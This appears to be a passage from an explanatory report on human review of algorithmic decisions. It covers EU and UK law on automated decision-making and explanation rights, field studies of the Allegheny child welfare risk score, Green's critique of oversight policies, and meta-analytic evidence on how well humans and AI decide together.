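After this ruling, a bank can't take a score outside Article 22 merely by employing a loan officer who follows it nearly every time. But the Court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether Article 22 applies if officers depart from the score in, say, one case out of five. An officer who agrees with the score in 97 percent of cases may be deferring to it, or may be reaching the same view independently because the score is good. To prove independent judgment, a bank would need a record of what its officers thought before they saw the score.

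OQ herself gained little, because SCHUFA told the Court that it had already erased the disputed score, and the ruling didn't oblige anybody to lend to her. The ruling bore most directly on the last of the four things a challenge can change, whether an organization may use the system at all.

### A fine for leaving people out

The Dutch data protection authority has since enforced Article 22 against Uber, fining it €824.99 million in August 2026. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights association brought in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems, without any human intervention, suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Drivers can't earn money on the platform while their accounts are blocked.

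Uber disputes part of this, saying that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Euronext news report *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that the company has appealed. Whatever the outcome, a finding that nobody was involved doesn't help to settle how much a reviewer must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

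### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

The SCHUFA judgment established who owes an explanation, and a case from Vienna dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company objected that this was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, since it had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

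That judgment was final, but the company provided nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again. The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

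An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK needed, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It first considered the wording of Article 15. Different language versions describe the "meaningful information" as useful, relevant or important, and the Court decided that these senses complement each other. It then considered the information's purpose, which is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article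 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If CK's actual assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain the procedure behind the actual one.

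The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to settle the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna more than five years after a court had first found in her favor. The ruling clarified her right to learn why the operator refused her a phone contract, but did not entitle her to the contract itself.

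### Whether a counterfactual is enough

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the applicant in the invented loan example that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result. It reveals neither the formula nor all the weights, so companies worried about trade secrets have reason to prefer it.

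However, one counterfactual would probably not satisfy the whole ruling. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, and a sentence about missed payments doesn't mention income or credit history. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, adds that people must understand how the system used the data. A lender could meet the requirement by listing the inputs and giving a counterfactual for each one that could have changed the result.

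The counterfactual must also be true of the model that produced the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had calculated one from the "equal weighting" account it gave CK, the counterfactual might have described a procedure that rated her highly. The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A merely plausible explanation can satisfy the looser standard of Zhu and colleagues, but it would not meet this requirement.

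Who can check that the explanation is faithful is less clear. The expert wanted CK to be able to check this herself by comparing her score with other people's. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and if the company invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy, the material goes first to an authority or a court. An applicant may therefore have to trust an official to confirm that the explanation is accurate.

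Even a faithful counterfactual explanation mainly helps applicants who dispute the facts it names. Those who think the model itself is unfair need other evidence, which researchers studying formal grounds for a challenge have tried to specify.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the cases in which organizations may make them. It would also have allowed a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have stopped loan applicants from arguing, as they can now, that the contract didn't require automation.

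The change seems unlikely to survive. The digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to have removed it. A joint draft report in the European Parliament largely preserves the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) describes the position's changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. Talks between the two institutions start only when the Parliament has agreed its own position, according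 to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until those talks produce a law, the existing Article 22 and the two judgments stand.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The GDPR says little about what a human reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Among them are systems that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or applications to educational institutions. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

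- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system makes recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
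- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the last two abilities provide causal power, while understanding the system and interpreting its output provide epistemic access. Only the item on automation bias concerns self-control, and it requires little, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still accept a wrong score at the end of a long day. The Act also requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

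Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, so a credit model can comply with it even if no officer ever overrides a score. Field studies would have to show whether reviewers use their powers.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt.

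Article 86 of the AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR because it applies even when a decision is not solely automated. A loan applicant could use it even if a loan officer had carefully weighed the credit score against everything else in the file. Where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions, that law applies instead.

Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, but a bank that buys scores from an agency generally can't say how the agency calculated them, a problem the SCHUFA judgment had already exposed. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to give deployers instructions that include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining the output. But Article 86 doesn't mention the procedure "actually applied", and a court may have to decide whether "the main elements of the decision" include the workings of the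 model.

### Later dates for high-risk systems

The obligations for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery or medical devices. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), delays to the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance contributed to the postponement.

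A stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A private lender that leaves its old credit model alone may therefore never have to meet Article 14. However, Orrick notes that systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits agency's risk model, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

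### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

British law has moved toward allowing automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox calls this a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026). An organization can now make significant decisions automatically on the basis of its legitimate interests, which EU law doesn't permit. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

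In return, the organization must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble the EU's, but a British lender that wants to refuse loans automatically no longer has to show that the law, a contract or the applicant's consent allows it.

The new law also defines "solely automated", which the EU regulation leaves to courts and regulators. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK regulator spells this out in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

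- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants the reviewer to meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO doesn't consider involvement meaningful when a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains.

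Many organizations fall short of this test. Employers often describe their recruitment software as decision support, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Like Article 14, the criteria focus on the reviewer's power and knowledge, so an officer who meets all five but has 90 seconds per file could still approve everything. Keeping a record of how the person took part, as the ICO advises, would at least give an auditor something to examine.

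The guidance isn't final. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and its *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the same subject, which had not appeared by early November, according to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

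### A reviewer and a reply

None of these rules requires a dialogue. They differ in who can intervene and in what the organization has to provide.

| Rule | What a person can do | What the organization must provide |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | The decision subject can express a view and contest | A human who can intervene, and an explanation of the procedure actually applied |
| AI Act Article 14 | The overseer can disregard, override or stop the system | A system the overseer can understand, interpret and interrupt |
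| AI Act Article 86 | The decision subject can ask for an explanation | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | The decision subject can make representations and contest | Information about the decision, and a human who can intervene |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring a conversation. An applicant receives an explanation, responds to it and gets an answer, generally within one month, saying what the organization has done about the request or why it has done nothing. But a lender can do all of this with two letters and an employee who can change the result. The employee doesn't have to put the applicant's argument to the model, and the model doesn't have to be able to take it into account. The lender can grant the loan without changing the score.

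The AI Act covers the exchange between the overseer and the system, but the overseer's part in it is a veto. Article 14 doesn't require the system to accept a reason or revise its recommendation. No provision links applicants' objections to this exchange either, so an objection need not reach the people who monitor the model, even if hundreds of applicants make the same one.

The law allows a lender to let applicants question a conversational system about a refusal, as long as a person remains available to intervene. In the EU, if the lender used the system to explain a solely automated decision, the system's answers would have to describe the procedure actually applied to the applicant's data. A plausible answer that didn't match the calculation would not meet the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard.

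## Human review of risk scores in Allegheny County and other agencies

Only field studies can show whether reviewers make good use of a legal power to reject a score. One of the most studied examples of a reviewed score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores reports of possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child welfare hotline have consulted it when deciding which families to investigate.

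### What the score predicts

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse. Counties can choose whether to investigate less urgent reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the tool applies only to these. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the hotline, says its workers make more than 80 decisions a day. It says that before the tool was introduced, workers investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. They had access to the families' records but could not use them all efficiently.

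The model draws on county records about the people named in a report, including earlier child welfare cases, jail and juvenile probation records, and use of mental health services. The first version, which the county used until November 2018, estimated the chance that each child would be placed outside the home within two years, and the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the current report. The tool turned both into scores from 1 to 20 and showed workers only the single highest score among all the children in the report. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, workers saw 15.

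*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick et al., 2019) explains why the county dropped the second prediction. A child could score highly because divorcing parents kept reporting each other. Reporting is also the most racially uneven step in the process, and screening staff often didn't think the high-scoring calls deserved an investigation. The new version also took the type of allegation into account, which workers had asked for. Their doubts therefore helped change the model for every later family, which overriding a single score could not have done.

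The remaining prediction, removal from home, is a decision by the authorities, so the model may be predicting how they will respond to a family rather than whether a child will come to harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested this against hospital records. After a high-risk report, the odds that a child would need treatment for an injury were 1.73 times those after other reports. The odds ratio was lower for Black children (1.41) than for other children (1.89). The score therefore carries some information about harm, but less for Black children, whose treatment has caused the most concern. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", which is broader than what the developers trained the model to predict.

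### What call workers see

A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners making their recommendation before they run the tool, which would protect them from anchoring on the score. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) instead describes screeners basing their recommendation partly on the score. In both accounts, the supervisor sees the score.

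In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, which called for an investigation. A supervisor could still dismiss the report but had to document the reason. For high-risk reports, the second version shows the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The software selects investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagrees has to justify the decision in writing. In 2019 about 24 percent of reports fell into this group. Another 4 percent got a low-risk message recommending dismissal, and for the remaining 72 percent workers saw the score on a bar running from green to red.

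The county has since widened the low-risk group. In 2019 it covered reports that scored below 11 and in which every child was at least 12 years old. By April 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and children as young as 7, so the software now suggests an answer for reports that workers once decided without a suggestion. Supervisors can override this default too, and the county says they regularly override both defaults. The caseworker who investigates the family never sees the score.

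Workers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and the only reason they can enter for thinking it wrong is an allegation type from a fixed list. They therefore oversee the tool without having a dialogue with it.

### When the score was wrong

During the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores, because live database queries returned zeros where a family's records contained other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. They compared the score workers saw with the one the model should have produced, for 11,802 reports on which workers were free to decide.

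They first checked that workers used the tool at all. Workers investigated around 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, but their choice of reports changed. Of the reports whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, workers investigated 58 percent before the launch and 71 percent afterwards.

Workers did not follow the score blindly, however. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30 percent of the rest. When the correct score called for mandatory investigation, workers were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

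Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated a smaller share of overrated reports only in the highest range, where they investigated 66 percent of all reports with a mandatory label and 57 percent of those labeled by mistake. Supervisors dismissed many of the mistakenly labeled reports. Some of the investigations that went ahead despite the mistake may have been justified, since a family could narrowly miss the threshold and still give cause for concern.

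De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers caught so many errors. Workers could open the original records, which still contained the information the tool had lost, and had time to inspect them. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool's lack of explanations may even have helped, because workers who saw a list of factors might not have gone back to the records.

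The fault hid facts that workers could find elsewhere, and De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as correct if it matched what the model would have calculated from complete data. The study therefore can't show whether workers would notice a flaw in the model itself, such as too much weight on old police records.

### The racial gap with and without workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy under which the county investigated every child who scored 15 or more and no one else. They originally found that the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with a 9-point gap when workers used the tool.

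The county then sent them better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations and got these shares of children investigated:

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
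| Score alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers kept most of the disparity that an automatic policy would have created out of their decisions, but the gap was hardly smaller than before the tool was introduced. Of all the cut-offs from 10 to 20, 15 produced the second-largest gap, although workers' decisions had a smaller gap than the score alone at every one. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool labels such scores high risk and because the policy would have led to about as many investigations as workers ordered.

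A gap alone doesn't prove unfairness, because one group of children may be in greater need. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured accuracy too. They counted an investigation as correct if the child later had to leave home or somebody soon reported the family again, and a dismissal as correct if neither happened. In the original data, decisions based on the score alone were correct for 51.0 percent of children, and workers' decisions for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, workers did better, with 50.4 percent against 48.4 percent for the score. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

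Even perfect data would not settle the question, because an investigation can lead to a removal, and nobody knows what would have happened to a child if the worker had decided differently. Workers were also judging whether a child was safe now, not trying to predict removals. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports one worker's view that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

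### What workers knew and what the county kept from them

To see how workers make such judgments, Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline office with nine call screeners and four supervisors. The researchers watched them take calls and make decisions, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

Workers relied heavily on facts the model did not have. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the tool. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative, and the workers opened an investigation. Screeners also asked why a person was calling. Repeated reports raise the score, but they may come from two parents in a dispute or from a caller who has misunderstood another culture's way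 of raising children.

Most workers could not say which data the tool used or how it weighed them, even after years of daily use, and one screener asked the researchers to explain it. The county had published detailed documents about the model but told its staff little, because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

The workers found ways around this. They bet with each other on what a score would be, and they ran the tool twice on the same report, once without a particular relative, to see how much that person's record mattered. Running the tool twice amounts to making a counterfactual explanation by hand, and one screener wanted the tool to offer this as a feature. The workers often guessed scores accurately, but some still surprised them. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had good epistemic access to the family but poor access to the system.

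Screeners could disagree with the tool, but the county's own review of the research acknowledges that some felt pressure to follow it, avoided the extra work of disagreeing, or believed managers discounted their feedback. The review still concludes that the county has used the tool prudently and that decisions have improved.

### What has happened to the tool

The tool is still in use. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarizes a second evaluation, which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers. The researchers compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool's launch with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Workers investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones, and removals after an investigation fell significantly. Removals fell less, and not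 significantly, among abuse reports, where the tool plays no part. This suggests that the tool and the policies around it may have contributed to the decline.

Other results are less clear. The share of investigated families for whom the county opened a case fell by 20 percent, but it also fell by 18.4 percent among abuse reports, so the tool was probably not the cause. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32 percent, but the change was not statistically significant.

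The county also cites a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that the racial gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three authors helped build the tool, though the county calls the study independent. Better support comes from *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection in which access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype.

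According to the incident database entry *Incident 502*, the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. *The Number That Knocks*, from the advocacy newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), says that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without any public findings. In another 2022 study, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others discussed such tools in groups. Many said they would rather give the money to families, an objection that supervisors cannot answer by overriding scores, however well they do it.

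In 2024 the county announced plans for a training module on how the tool works and for feedback to screeners on when their overrides help or do harm. It also planned to measure the effect on children's safety.

### Police and judges with the same freedom

Workers elsewhere have had similar freedom to reject a computer's output and have used it less well. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers had to check the system's matches and could ignore them. The officers showed automation bias, judging matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

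Judges in several American states and counties made the opposite mistake, often rejecting a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial and detaining more people as a result. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. An agency therefore can't judge the quality of human review only by how often its staff disagree with the score.

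Caseworkers can also disregard a score without much thought. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually kept the decision and said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. That criticism may be right, and it matches what workers told researchers in Allegheny, but a caseworker who explains every conflict this way is not really checking the score or their own judgment.

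### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, 14 stress the discretion of the person who decides, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Drawing on evidence of this kind, he argues that all of them rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms.

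Green thinks most research suggests that people can't oversee algorithms effectively. People tend to reject good advice from algorithms and accept bad advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which Green argues is harder than making the predictions.

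He also objects that by promising human oversight, the policies make doubtful systems look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the employees who use it. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" detective work.

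Green sees the same problem in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's worries about its errors still apply.

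He would allow both algorithms and human review, but he wants agencies to justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable regardless of accuracy, as he believes police facial recognition is. It would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the algorithm is trustworthy but the decision still needs discretion, people should have the main role in deciding and use the algorithm only as far as research shows a benefit.

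The agency would also have to show that its form of oversight works by testing it on ordinary people and then on its own staff, and keep monitoring it after adoption. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for this step is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

### Green's argument applied to Allegheny

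Allegheny is the main exception to Green's claim about people's abilities. He mentions De-Arteaga's result but sets it against a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. The hotline also suggests why his general argument about checking is too strong. Screeners needed to notice that a father was in jail or that a record was missing, not to predict better than the model. They could do so because they had information the model lacked. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs doesn't have this advantage.

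Green's argument about legitimacy holds up better. The county has defended the tool by pointing to its workers' discretion, and Green quotes its claim that there are few unintended harms because workers are willing to use that discretion. Workers' vigilance did work as a safeguard, but the county gave them little information about how the tool behaves, and some felt pressure to agree with it.

Allegheny County would meet some of Green's requirements. It held a competitive selection process, commissioned an ethical review, and published its methods and evaluations. It also consulted the community, although Green wants the public to have the stronger power to refuse. The requirement for proof in advance is harder to meet. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that an experiment showing workers wrong scores for real families would be unethical, and that workers may behave differently with invented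 calls. Before launch, an agency could therefore test its reviewers only on simulated cases, and it would learn how they handle real errors only afterwards. The continued monitoring that Green calls for would partly address this problem.

### The conditions under which workers caught errors

Like the Allegheny workers, the London officers and the American judges were allowed to disagree with the algorithm. The effort required to disagree may matter more than the permission. The British regulator asks whether a reviewer has the authority to alter a decision. A supervisor at the Allegheny hotline has that authority, but must write a justification to dismiss a high-risk report and nothing comparable to investigate one. This makes it easier to let a wrongly high score stand, and workers caught fewer errors of that kind.

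Access to extra information is the condition with the most support. Allegheny's screeners could talk to callers and open the original records. Researchers in Colorado found that child welfare staff relied less on an algorithm when they had better information from other sources.

Using that information takes time. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about six and a half minutes each, after screeners had already done the research. If an agency cut this time, or reduced the file to a score and a summary, supervisors could still override the score, but that power might be much less useful.

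Training is the condition most likely to weaken over time. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it important that workers had learned to read the records before the score was introduced, and asked whether later recruits would catch errors as reliably. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

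## What 106 experiments found about people and AI deciding together

Allegheny's records weren't enough to tell whether the workers or the score decided better. Experiments on cases with known answers can measure how well people decide with and without an AI system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 such experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). On average, people did better with an AI's help than without it, but the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

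### Putting different experiments on one scale

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it described an original experiment and reported how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 results because many experiments tested several arrangements or measured several outcomes.

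One experiment might count correct diagnoses and another might measure the error in a price forecast, so their raw scores can't simply be averaged. An effect size puts their results on a common scale. The one used here, Hedges' g, divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. It then applies a small correction for experiments with few participants.

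g ≈ (average of people with AI − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose loan officers working alone get 70 of 100 test cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If officers with AI help average 75, g is about 0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which would raise the officers in the lending example from 70 to about 76. They did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23), by about two points in the example. The average pair therefore fell short of complementarity, which requires beating both the person alone and the AI alone.

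Which comparison matters depends on whether the AI could decide alone. Where law or ethics requires a person, the gain over unaided people is more useful, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. An agency that keeps human reviewers because it expects them to make decisions more accurate needs the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone. The gain over unaided people may be somewhat inflated, because the analysis found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helped. It found no such signs for the other comparison.

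### Deciding, creating, and who was stronger

The results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7 percent of the variation in the second comparison to real differences between experiments rather than to chance in who took part. Two of those differences mattered most.

| Type of experiment | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
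| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |

About 85 percent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, such as diagnosing a patient or spotting a faked video. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, such as writing or making images. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this helps. Credit and benefit decisions, as agencies usually organize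 them, resemble the decision experiments.

Two tasks from a single research group show the effect of relative strength. Both used the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

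Neither explanations nor telling people how confident the AI was made a significant difference to either comparison. But in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so these results offer little evidence about dialogue.

### One hundred cases

An invented example shows how a person and an AI can fall short together. A loan officer and a credit model judge the same 100 applications, and the lender knows the right answer to each.

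| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 60 | 20 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 10 |

The model is right in 80 cases and the officer in 70. If the officer judges each application first, then sees the model's answer, and keeps any answer they agree on, the model's advice matters only in the 30 cases where they disagree.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios for such cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept their answer.

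RAIR = correct switches ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

The officer and the model together get the 60 cases on which both were right, plus a share of the 20 and a share of the 10:

joint score = 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

If RAIR is 0.75 and RSR is 0.3, the officer makes 60 + 15 + 3 = 78 correct decisions. That is eight more than the officer would make alone, but the lender would have had 80 by following the model every time.

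An officer who always followed the model would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, which gives 80. Any other score comes from overriding it. In this example, the officer overrides the model wrongly in five cases and rightly in three, which costs two correct decisions. To beat 80, the right overrides must outnumber the wrong ones:

10 × RSR > 20 × (1 − RAIR)

To beat the model, the pair would need an RSR above 0.5 if RAIR is 0.75, or a RAIR above 0.85 if RSR is 0.3. If RAIR is 0.5 or lower, the pair can't beat the model even if the officer never gives up a right answer. The pair could score at most 90, because neither the officer nor the model is right in the remaining ten cases.

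Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this condition holds generally. When the AI is more accurate than the person and the person keeps every answer they agree on, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's right overrides outnumber the wrong ones.

They also counted overrides in seven medical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In three of the studies, clinicians with the AI were more accurate than either alone, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, and wrong overrides outnumbered right ones. For example, twelve radiologists reading knee scans were right to override the AI 202 times and wrong to do so 238 times.

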